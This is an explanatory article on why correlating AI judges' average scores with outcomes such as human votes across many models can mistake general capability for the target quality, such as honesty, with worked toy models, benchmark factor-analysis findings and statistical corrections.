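# How general capability confounds the validation of AI judges across models

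## How AI judges are validated by comparing models

An AI judge is a language model, or a scoring procedure built on one, that grades the outputs of AI models. Developers use judges to compare models, label data and give feedback during training, because judges can grade answers much faster than people can. Often they want the judge to measure one property of an answer, such as honesty or harmlessness, which is called the judge's target quality.

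A common way to check that an AI judge measures the intended trait is to run it on many models and see whether the models with high scores also do well on something observed separately, such as votes from human users. But strong models tend to beat weak ones at almost everything. If an "honesty" judge responds only to how strong a model is, its scores will probably still line up with the votes, and it will pass. Statisticians call this confounding, where a variable nobody meant to measure (here, general capability) moves together with the one they care about. Researchers can't separate the two using only the judge's scores and the votes.

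### What a judge does and why labels are scarce

A developer sets up a judge by writing a prompt that contains a criterion ("rate the honesty of this answer from 1 to 10"), the answer to grade, and sometimes a reference answer. The judge can grade one answer at a time, choose between two, or rank a list. It returns a score or a verdict, often with an explanation.

The obvious way to check those scores is to have people grade the same answers and compare the grades answer by answer, but good human grades are expensive. Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, reserve the word "gold" for grades from someone who knows the topic and had the question themselves. They cite TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations, where one task takes six contractors two to four weeks and typically yields judged results for only a few tens of queries.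 Cheaper graders have to guess what the real user wanted, and an AI judge has much the same limitation.

So developers often use an outcome instead, meaning a result they observe separately from the judge, such as human votes or success on a task. Many outcomes are already available on public leaderboards, with one number per model.

### The procedure

Suppose a company has built an honesty judge. The company picks a set of models to test (the model panel) and gives each of these evaluated models the same few hundred prompts. The judge scores every answer, and the company averages the scores for each model. It then looks up an outcome for each model, such as its rating from human voters. The correlation between the average scores and the outcomes, with one data point per model, is called the system-level correlation. It is 1 if the two rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 if they have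 no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises.

In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) ran a large-scale version of this procedure with judges of general answer quality. They had 48 judges score the answers of 63 models to 500 difficult prompts, which produced about 1.5 million scores. They turned each judge's scores into a ranking of the models and compared it with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where users read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The best judge reached 0.83, which means it ordered roughly 92% of the pairs the same way as the human voters.

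Gera and colleagues explicitly assume that a good judge should produce a ranking close to the human one. That seems right, but people who use the procedure to approve a judge rely on a different claim, that a judge whose ranking is close to the human one must be good.

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that a large and varied panel of search systems makes a high correlation easier to get. Adding some very weak systems can raise the correlation even if the judge can't tell the top systems apart, which are often the ones a developer has to choose between.

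### Agreement on models and agreement on answers

A judge can have a high system-level correlation and still be wrong about most individual answers. In the invented example below, four models answer the same five prompts, and a judge and a human reviewer each pass or fail every answer.

| Model | Prompts where the judge passes the answer | Prompts where the reviewer passes it | Judge's pass rate | Reviewer's pass rate | Same verdict |
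|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 20% | 20% | 3 of 5 |
| B | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 40% | 40% | 1 of 5 |
| C | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 60% | 60% | 1 of 5 |
| D | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 80% | 80% | 3 of 5 |

The two pass rates are identical for each model, so the system-level correlation is 1. Item-level agreement (how often the judge matches the outcome on individual answers) is 8 out of 20. Random verdicts with the same pass rates would match on 12 of the 20 on average, so this judge does worse than chance at telling which answers the reviewer would pass.

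Conversely, a judge can have high item-level agreement and still rank the models wrongly. Gera and colleagues describe a judge that makes few mistakes overall but makes most of them in favor of one model.

Real data show a milder version of the pattern in the invented table. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges evaluate 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine models, each with a human vote. They measured item-level agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They also had the judges repeat 500 of the comparisons to see how often three runs gave the same verdict.

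| Judge | Item-level agreement (kappa) | Agreement of model rankings (tau) | Same verdict in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 86.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 80.7% |

Haiku's kappa is low, yet its ranking matches the human one on 34 of the 36 pairs of models. That isn't suspicious in itself. Each comparison has only one user's vote, and these votes are noisy, so even a very good judge would disagree with many of them. Over hundreds of comparisons, the noise mostly cancels out.

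Averaging can't cancel steady differences between models, whether in honesty, fluency, length, factual accuracy or general capability. The models' average scores therefore reflect the target quality (if the judge detects it at all) mixed with everything else about the models that the judge responds to.

### Reliability and validity

The last column of Han and Kim's results shows reliability, which is whether repeating a measurement gives the same result. Validity is whether it measures the right thing. A judge must be reliable to be valid, but it can easily be reliable without being valid. Luna, for example, gave the same verdict three times in a row on about four fifths of the repeated comparisons, yet those verdicts were almost unrelated to the human voters' preferences.

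A judge's agreement with humans can also depend on which humans it is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores with those of two panels of people who had graded the same 1,600 summaries. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. Both panels' combined ratings were reliable, so noise among the crowdworkers doesn't explain the gap.

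Two aspects of validity matter most here. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes convergent validity as correlation with other, already validated measures of the same property. Discriminant validity means that a measure of one property should correlate with a measure of another only as far as the two properties are related.

In one of their examples, some American hospitals and insurers looked for the patients with the greatest need for extra care, using software that treated the cost of past care as a stand-in for need. Cost tracks need, but it also tracks access to care, and Black patients had much lower costs than white patients with the same needs. In one such system, only 18% of the patients the software picked out were Black. A check that correlated cost with need would have looked encouraging, because the two are related. Researchers found the fault when they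 asked what else cost was correlated with.

For an honesty judge, the matching question is how closely its scores follow general capability. Strong models may really be somewhat more honest than weak ones. If they are, a valid honesty judge's scores should correlate with capability, but nobody knows in advance how strongly. So a correlation with capability doesn't show that a judge is invalid, though it does leave open what the judge is measuring.

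In practice, most of the evidence for AI judges is convergent. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) found in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that early studies of AI judges relied primarily on correlations with human grades. They also review work in which judges mixed up separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance, which is a failure of discriminant validity. The practice was much the same a year later. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) offer people who build judges a list of 45 questions to answer about their work. In the workflow they drew from the literature, people typically assess validity at the end by correlating the judge's scores with a reference measure of their choice. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues accept these correlations as evidence of convergent validity, but object that they cover only one aspect of validity.

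Jacobs and Wallach warn that if the reference measure has the same flaw as the new measure, the two will agree because of the flaw, which gives a "false sense of security". For example, several tools that predict reoffending count arrests as if they were crimes. Their scores would likely correlate with each other, but we would learn little from this about who commits crimes.

### Common causes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (1999) opens with two geysers about a mile apart that erupt at irregular intervals, but nearly always at the same moment. The natural guess is that something underground feeds both, not that one sets off the other. That underground source is a common cause, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate without either affecting the other.

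Thomas and colleagues give an example from web search. A new measure of relevance might agree with what users click on because both respond to whether a page has the search terms in its title. That agreement would not validate the measure, since neither the measure nor the clicks would track relevance.

The honesty judge's scores and the human votes don't cause each other, so if their correlation isn't a fluke, they share a cause. The developer hopes that honest models get high scores from the judge because they are honest, and that people prefer them for the same reason. But the shared cause could instead be capability, which gives a model's answers a polish that both the judge and the voters reward. This second explanation has some support, since benchmark scores of all sorts tend to rise and fall together across models. Both explanations predict the same scores and votes, so a high correlation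 across models can't by itself show that the judge measures honesty.

In *RAGCap-Bench*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied systems that answer hard questions by planning and running their own web searches. They tested whether AI judges could grade the intermediate steps, such as picking out useful evidence from the search results. They sampled 500 complete runs and had three judges score each step from 1 to 10. Nobody had graded these steps by hand, so they averaged each judge's scores over each run and correlated the averages with whether the final answer was correct. For evidence extraction, the correlations were 0.210 for the judge built on Qwen3-8B, 0.113 for Qwen3-32B and 0.528 for the much larger Qwen3-235B.

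This correlation is across runs rather than models, but the same worry applies. An easy question tends to produce both tidy evidence and a correct answer, whether or not the evidence made the difference. The runs also came from experiments with three models of very different sizes. If the sample mixed them, a strong model's runs could look better at every step and also end in more correct answers. The figure of 0.528 shows that the largest judge's scores carry information about success, but not that this information is about evidence extraction.

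Lin and colleagues did raise this worry about another part of their work, a set of multiple-choice questions on the same skills. Across three models, scores on these questions rose with success on the full task. To check whether model size explained both, they compared four models of similar size. The two measures still ranked the models in the same order, with success on the full task ranging from 1.33% to 20%. This is good evidence that size isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out general capability, because models of similar size can differ enormously in capability, and these four did. The weakest was a base model, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions.

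### Observing models and changing one thing

All the checks so far observe models as they are. Two models from different companies differ in size, training data, age and writing style, so comparing their average scores can't show which difference the judge responded to. The alternative is to intervene by changing one thing, holding the rest fixed, and seeing how the judge's score changes. To test a judge of honest citation, for example, one could take a good answer and replace a real source with an invented one, leaving every other word alone. Because the edited answer comes from the same model and is just as fluent, a difference in general capability can't explain a drop in score.

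Thomas and colleagues recommend such "controlled degradations" and have used them on search systems and chatbots. For instance, they removed sources to test measures of how well evidence supports an answer. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges on two kinds of small edits. Some edits changed the property under test, which should change the verdict, and others changed only the wording or tone, which should not. The judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when they should but only 0.319 for changing it when they should, so they missed much of what they were meant to detect.

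Correlations across models remain common partly because they can use existing leaderboards, whereas an intervention requires someone to make edits and be sure which version is better. That judgment can be easy in news search, where a newer report of a story is usually better than an older one. But Thomas and colleagues caution that for subjective qualities such as relevance or satisfaction, a valid judge might reasonably disagree with the person who made the edit.

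## Evidence that one capability factor runs through most model scores

The honesty judge is in doubt because models that do well on one benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers) usually do well on others, even when the subjects have little in common. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compared how the benchmarks in its collection rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as math or coding, and 0.68 between those in different categories. So a model's rank on a math test typically predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another math test.

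When nearly all benchmark scores correlate across models, a single number per model can summarize most of the information in those scores. The dimension this number measures is called the capability factor. Researchers usually look for it with principal component analysis or factor analysis, which give somewhat different estimates of how much of the variation in scores it explains.

### How the two methods work

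The invented table below shows eight models' scores on three benchmarks. Each score is 50, plus or minus 20 for the model's general capability, and plus or minus 10 for something specific to that benchmark.

| Model | Math | Coding | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| E | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| F | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| G | 20 | 40 | 20 |
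| H | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Any two of the columns correlate at 0.8.

Principal component analysis first rescales each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the three benchmarks have a total variance of 3. It then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. (The squared weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always increase the variance.) Here the three weights are equal, so this first principal component is the average score on a different scale. Its variance is 2.6, which is 87% of the total. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until no variance is left.

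If K benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

The first principal component tends to explain a large share of the variance when a table has few benchmarks. Two benchmarks that correlate at only 0.5 give a share of 75%, while twenty benchmarks with the same correlation between every pair give 52.5%.

Factor analysis starts from an assumption about where scores come from. With one factor, each rescaled score is

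score = loading × factor + remainder

A benchmark's loading is how strongly it depends on the factor. The remainder of its score is specific to that benchmark and includes measurement error. Since the remainders don't correlate, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings. If every pair correlates at 0.8, each loading is about 0.89. The square of the loading is the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor explains, here 80%.

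That is the right answer for this table. Principal component analysis overshoots it by 7 points because its component adds up the specific tens along with the general twenties. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that principal component analysis amounts to factor analysis with every remainder set to zero. If a benchmark's odd formatting rules cause some models to make errors, factor analysis can put those errors in the remainder, but principal component analysis lets them affect its estimate of capability.

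With either method, researchers must also decide how many dimensions are real. A common test is parallel analysis, which repeats the calculation on random tables of the same shape and keeps only the dimensions from the original table that are larger than those the random tables usually produce.

### What researchers have found

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) wanted to predict how well language models would do on complicated tasks without training new ones. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, they applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 base models on tests of knowledge, common sense, math, programming and truthfulness. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first was a weighted average of all the tests, while the second mostly reflected math and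 coding. Within each model family, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, applied factor analysis to the scores of 591 open models on 12 tests, after removing near-duplicates from an initial 3,862 models. Every correlation among the tests was positive, with an average of 0.73. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, calculated as the average of its 12 squared loadings. The equivalent figure for people taking intelligence tests is 40 to 50%. Ilić and Gignac caution that their tests were narrower than a good human test battery, which may have inflated the share. Three of the 12 were sets of knowledge questions that correlated with one another at 0.98 or more.

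More recent models show much the same pattern. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept only one factor, which explained 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 leading models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model accounted for over 90% of the variation on benchmarks the models shared. They predicted the rest of a model's scores from its scores on five benchmarks, with a median error of about 4 points.

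The share of variance that the first component explains depends heavily on which models and tests are included. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports only about half for a broad collection that includes vision tests and video games. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports 95% for 23 cybersecurity tasks, but with only ten models. Scores on some tests barely follow the factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models a set of visual pattern puzzles, and the scores correlated at just 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. They tested at most ten models this way, so the true correlation could be much higher.

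These studies are also less independent than they look. Ruan and colleagues, Ilić and Gignac, and Kearns all used versions of one public ranking of open models, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) note that many of its entries are modified copies of a few underlying models, so its thousands of rows contain far fewer separate cases. They compared six possible structures for the answers of more than 4,000 of these models. A structure with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark, much like the invented table above, best predicted the answers they had held back, but only by a narrow margin.

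### How much of the factor is release date

Newer models are better at almost everything, so a table that mixes old and new models would show a strong factor even if models of the same age had unrelated strengths. Epoch AI gives the example of a benchmark covering models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on nearly any test.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tried to separate the two using 12 benchmarks from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company that was also the source of Haznitrama and colleagues' scores. Only 96 configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) had all 12 scores. For each benchmark, Zhu predicted the scores from release date, subtracted the predictions and ran the factor analysis again on what was left. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G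 in AGI*, did the same with principal component analysis on a smaller set of models released up to 2025.

| Data | Cases | Share before removing date | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, all configurations | 96 | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Zhu, one row per model | 89 | 90.2% | 66.1% |
| Krakauer, five benchmarks | 19 | 90% | 77% |
| Krakauer, four benchmarks | 22 | 93% | 81% |

Krakauer's percentages aren't directly comparable with Zhu's. Krakauer reports shares of the total variance, while Zhu reports shares of the common variance, which excludes variance specific to each benchmark.

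The drops look similar but are uncertain. The 95% interval for Zhu's main estimate runs from a fall of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3, so the data are compatible with no drop. Zhu points out that removing the effect of date also removes real progress, because later models are more capable. The adjusted shares describe how models compare with others of their own age, and one factor still dominates. In both studies, parallel analysis kept exactly one dimension after the adjustment.

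Krakauer's second doubt is that the factor may be splitting into separate factors. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% after that, when models trained for long chains of reasoning arrived. One explanation is that developers had begun to specialize. But the last group has only four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few for a statistical conclusion. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so a single unusual one could change the figure a lot.

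The factor remains strong in larger and later samples. In Zhu's data, from July 2026, the first principal component still explained 79.4% of the total variance. When Zhu used the other benchmarks to predict scores on four tests of paid work and tool use, a simple average explained 77% of the variance and three factors explained 81%. This gain appeared with linear prediction methods but reversed with methods based on decision trees, so the structure that a single number misses is probably real but small.

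### One factor need not be one ability

The factor describes a pattern of correlations between model scores, which doesn't establish that each model has a single underlying capacity. Krakauer borrows a distinction from research on human intelligence between "psychometric g", the pattern of correlations between tests, and "psychological g", a single mental capacity that might cause the pattern. Many psychologists accept psychometric g but reject psychological g. One old alternative explanation is that every test draws on a sample of many small abilities, and that scores correlate because the samples overlap.

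Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. A developer with a large budget would then improve its models' math and coding through separate efforts.

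The second component in Epoch AI's data is slight evidence for the contingent world. Several of Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it, and they were good at carrying out tasks on computers but relatively weak at vision and advanced math. This fits what people generally thought Anthropic prioritized. However, the component was only borderline significant.

A third candidate is the model's size. Kearns argues that the dominant factor among 4,395 open models is mostly a proxy for the number of parameters (the adjustable values a model learns in training). Zhu reports that when Kearns adjusted the scores for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which leaves most of the correlation in place. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of parameters and their general factor, so size explains some of the factor but far from all of it.

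The confounding in validating an AI judge is the same whether a model's strength comes from one ability or from many that developers improved together. The difference matters more for the remedy, because if abilities are separate, it should be easier to find or train models that are good at one thing and bad at another, which researchers can use to test what a judge responds to.

### Whether the factor reaches safety

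Most of the tests so far measure capability, but judges are often meant to measure qualities like honesty or harmlessness. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They labeled each benchmark with the concept it was meant to test, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal of harmful requests, and set aside eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. If the labels correspond to different things, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do.

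Desai and colleagues found that model rankings under different capability labels often correlated as strongly as rankings under the same label, except in summarization. They also found that one ability score per model predicted individual answers to reasoning and knowledge questions about as well as two separate scores did. They didn't remove the capability factor before making these comparisons, so reasoning and knowledge could still differ in ways that the factor hides.

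The safety benchmarks were far less uniform. Those labeled refusal, bias or safety detection often had correlations near or below zero with others under the same label. A word like "bias" may cover several unrelated things, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these tests are badly made. But these low correlations do mean that one can't assume every safety score rises with capability.

Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to one another. BBQ, a popular test of social bias, shows how this can happen. One of its questions mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there's no way to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like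 the other bias benchmarks.

Capability can also lower a safety score. DecodingTrust-Fair has models use a person's age, education, race and gender to predict whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year, then measures how much the predictions differ between groups. Scores on this benchmark had a strong negative correlation with scores on knowledge benchmarks. A model that has learned more about real inequality may predict larger gaps and so score worse.

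The risk of confounding depends on which quality the judge is meant to measure, and a developer has to measure that risk for each judge. A judge that assessed social bias with questions like those in BBQ would be at high risk.

### A shared scoring method as a second common cause

Besides capability, a shared scoring method could also make benchmarks rank models alike. To test this, Desai and colleagues took the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks and tried to predict the correlation between each pair from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The formats were multiple choice, open answers that a program checks for an exact match, and open answers that an AI judge grades.

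Sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.275, about twice the 0.138 for sharing a concept. With the formats grouped into two, AI judge or anything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058. So whether both benchmarks used an AI judge predicted how similarly they ranked models better than whether they tested the same concept.

A natural explanation is that judges favor certain styles of answer. If they give higher scores to long, confident answers, then any two benchmarks they grade will favor models that write that way, even if one tests reasoning and the other refusal. But the benchmarks that use judges may also be alike in other ways, such as the kinds of questions they contain. Open answers alone don't seem to be the reason, because benchmarks with open answers and exact-match scoring didn't separate cleanly from multiple-choice ones.

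In essay grading, the halo effect occurs when a good impression of one trait, such as style, raises the marks for others, such as organization. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in twelve AI judges and found leftover correlations between traits that averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. On both sets of essays where the study compared the judges directly with two human raters, no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more susceptible human.

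In *AGC-Bench* (2026), a collection of creativity tests, one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance across six creative domains and 83 models. That factor could be creativity, but it could also be general capability or a product of how the tests are scored. These two alternatives need separate checks because capability is a property of the models being evaluated, while the scoring method depends on the grader. The study tested both, and the single factor remained each time.

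For the honesty judge, a shared scoring method is most worrying when the outcome is another benchmark that an AI judge grades. Both judges may give higher scores to longer or more confident answers. Equally capable models can differ in these traits, so adjusting for capability wouldn't remove the resulting correlation. Human votes avoid a shared grader, although people may favor some of the same traits. An outcome that a program can check, such as whether code runs correctly, avoids this bias almost entirely, but more capable models will still tend to do better on it.

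## How a shared cause produces a high correlation

A toy model with invented numbers shows how high a correlation capability can produce by itself. Give every evaluated model a capability C and an honesty level Q. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the panel, and they are independent, so strong models are no more honest than weak ones. The outcome Y, say a model's rating from human voters, is

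Y = 0.9C + 0.3Q + noise

where "noise" covers everything else that affects the votes. Two judges both claim to measure honesty. Judge A responds only to capability, while judge B also responds to honesty:

A = 0.9C + noise

B = 0.9C + 0.3Q + noise

Each noise term is independent of everything else and just large enough to give Y, A and B a variance of 1. The variances of independent terms add, so Y gets 0.81 of its variance from capability (0.9 squared), 0.09 from honesty and 0.10 from noise. Judge B has the same breakdown, while Judge A gets 0.81 from capability and 0.19 from noise.

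### Where the correlations come from

When two variables have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their correlation is the average of their product. Multiplying A by Y gives several terms, but any term that pairs two independent variables averages to zero. The only remaining term is 0.9C × 0.9C, and C² averages 1, so judge A's correlation with the outcome is 0.81. For judge B, 0.3Q × 0.3Q also remains, which adds 0.09 and brings the correlation to 0.90.

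So a judge that can't detect honesty at all gets 0.81, which many people would call very good. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a comparison of 54 AI judges with human graders, set its first bar at 0.80, and 36 judges cleared it. (Those correlations were across single answers, and the study added a second test because it didn't consider a high correlation sufficient.)

The geneticist Sewall Wright gave the general rule in *Statistical Methods in Biology*. It uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects and a coefficient on each arrow. To get the correlation between two variables, one multiplies the coefficients along each path that connects them, directly or through a common cause, and adds up the products. Judge A and the outcome are connected only through capability, so their correlation is 0.9 × 0.9. Each 0.9 is also that variable's correlation with capability. So if capability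 is the only thing a judge shares with the outcome, their correlation is the judge's correlation with capability times the outcome's correlation with capability.

A few modest common causes can together produce as high a correlation as one strong cause, because their contributions add. If a judge and the voters both responded to capability with a coefficient of 0.7 and to answer length with a coefficient of 0.5, and capability and length were independent, the correlation between judge and voters would be 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74.

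We can't use the rule to work backwards from a correlation to its causes. Wright warned that a diagram often has more unknown coefficients than known correlations, and that no quantitative interpretation is warranted until new facts are found. For example, a single correlation of 0.81 could also arise if voters cared mostly about honesty and the judge measured honesty well, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

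Adding two imaginary scorers to the toy model makes the problem worse:

| Scorer | Correlation with capability | Correlation with honesty | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Judge B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Perfect measure of capability | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Perfect measure of honesty | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The perfect measure of capability has the same correlation as judge B, so a developer couldn't tell them apart from this correlation alone, even with unlimited data. The perfect measure of honesty has the lowest correlation because these voters care much more about capability. A developer who picked the scorer with the highest correlation would reject the only one that measures just honesty.

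### A wider panel raises the correlation

The 0.81 also depends on how much the models in the panel differ in capability. Suppose the developer swaps in a panel where the standard deviation of C is s instead of 1, and leaves everything else alone. Capability now contributes 0.81s² to the variance of Y, A and B, and each has 0.19 from other sources. The correlations become

judge A: 0.81s² / (0.81s² + 0.19)

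judge B: (0.81s² + 0.09) / (0.81s² + 0.19)

| Standard deviation of capability | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.47 |

Both judges stay the same in every row. When the standard deviation of capability is 0.3, judge A looks poor and judge B looks decent, but when it is 2, both look excellent and their correlations differ by only 0.03. A panel that runs from GPT-2 XL to Claude Opus 4.5 would have an even wider spread of capability. The last row, where all models are equally capable, gives the partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after adjusting for capability.

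People who study exams and hiring call this effect range restriction, and they usually worry about the opposite case, where a narrow range of ability lowers the correlation. A medical school sees later grades only for the applicants it admitted, who all did well on the entrance exam, so the exam seems to predict little. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* cites the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an exam's value for selection by how well it ranks the people it selected.

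A correction exists. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, which is about how far bosses agree when they rate the same workers, uses the formula

full-range value = 1 − u² × (1 − restricted value)

where u is the restricted standard deviation of the ratings divided by the unrestricted one. In the toy model, cutting the standard deviation of capability to 0.3 cuts that of the scores to 0.51, so u² is 0.26. Putting in judge A's 0.28 gives back 0.81.

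That is the right answer for an exam, since the school chooses among all applicants. But for an honesty judge, the correction would restore exactly the part of the correlation that comes from capability. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* says the main problem with such corrections is finding the variance of the appropriate reference population, even in hiring, where there is a real pool of applicants. There is no natural pool of language models. The best candidate seems to be the set of models the developer will actually use the judge on, which is often narrow.

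### Averaging over answers raises it too

So far each model has had one score and one outcome. In practice both are averages over many answers, and an influence that is negligible in a single answer can dominate the averages.

Suppose capability supplies only 4% of the variance of a single judge score and 4% of the variance of a single outcome, and the rest is independent noise. Each then correlates with capability at 0.2 (the square root of 0.04), and by the product rule they correlate with each other at 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Nobody would be impressed by this judge. But a model's capability is the same for all of its answers, so averaging leaves that part alone, while it divides the variance of the noise by the number of answers n. The correlation between the averages is

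0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96/n)

With 10 answers per model, this is 0.29. It reaches 0.68 with 50 answers, 0.89 with 200 and 0.98 with 1,000.

Researchers working on automatic summarization have found the same effect of averaging and have reasonably welcomed it. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) recommended scoring each summarization system on all the available test documents, not just the ones people had graded, because this gives a far better estimate of the system's true score. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024) found that its metric correlated more strongly with human ratings of relevance as it used more summaries per system. But averaging helps a metric that responds consistently to systems' general capability as much as it helps one that responds consistently to relevance.

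Averaging alone doesn't produce the high correlation. If someone shuffled all the answers into random groups and averaged each group, the correlation would stay around 0.04, because capability would no longer differ much between groups. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports a check of this kind. The study compared how long people took over content moderation decisions with how many tokens AI models used to reason about them, and calculated the correlations from averages over groups of similar decisions. When it grouped the decisions at random instead, 1,000 times over, no random grouping produced a correlation as high as the real one for any model. The same check on an AI judge would show that its correlation comes from differences between models, but not which differences.

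Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* used the 1930 US census to correlate the share of residents who were Black with the share who were illiterate. The correlation was 0.946 across nine regions and 0.773 across the 48 states. Among individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was only 0.203. Foreign-born people were slightly more likely to be illiterate (a correlation of 0.118), but regions with more of them had less illiteracy (−0.619), probably because immigrants had settled where the native-born population was relatively well educated.

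Robinson also worked out how the levels fit together. Applied to a judge, the relation is

item-level r = a × b × (r between models) + √(1 − a²) × √(1 − b²) × (r within models)

Here a² is the share of the variance in single judge scores that lies between models, b² is the same share for outcomes, and the correlation "between models" uses each model's long-run average. With both shares at 4%, the formula becomes 0.04 × (r between) + 0.96 × (r within). The between-model and within-model correlations can take almost any values independently of each other. If the judge tends to give slightly higher scores to worse answers within each model, for a correlation of −0.1, while the long-run averages correlate perfectly, the item-level correlation is −0.056. A higher score on a single answer then predicts a slightly worse outcome, but model averages over 200 answers would still correlate at 0.88.

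The jump appears in modern data. *How group structure impacts the numbers at risk for coronary artery disease* compared a genetic risk score with a risk score based on nongenetic factors. The correlation was 0.009 across 263,087 people in a British health study and 0.39 across the averages of the 21 centers that examined them. With only 21 data points, however, a correlation of 0.39 could easily be due to chance.

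### How little twenty models can show

AI judges have the same problem, because a system-level correlation has only one data point per model, however many answers the judge scored. The standard way to get a margin of error is to convert the correlation r to

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n independent models. For r = 0.81, z is 1.127. With 20 models the standard error is 0.243, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.652 to 1.602. Converted back, that is a correlation between 0.57 and 0.92.

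| Independent models | 95% interval around 0.81 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.57 to 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.69 to 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.73 to 0.87 |

Judge B's 0.90 is inside the interval for 20 models. Comparing the two judges directly on the same panel is more sensitive than comparing their separate intervals, but if their noise is independent, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level would still require about 70 models.

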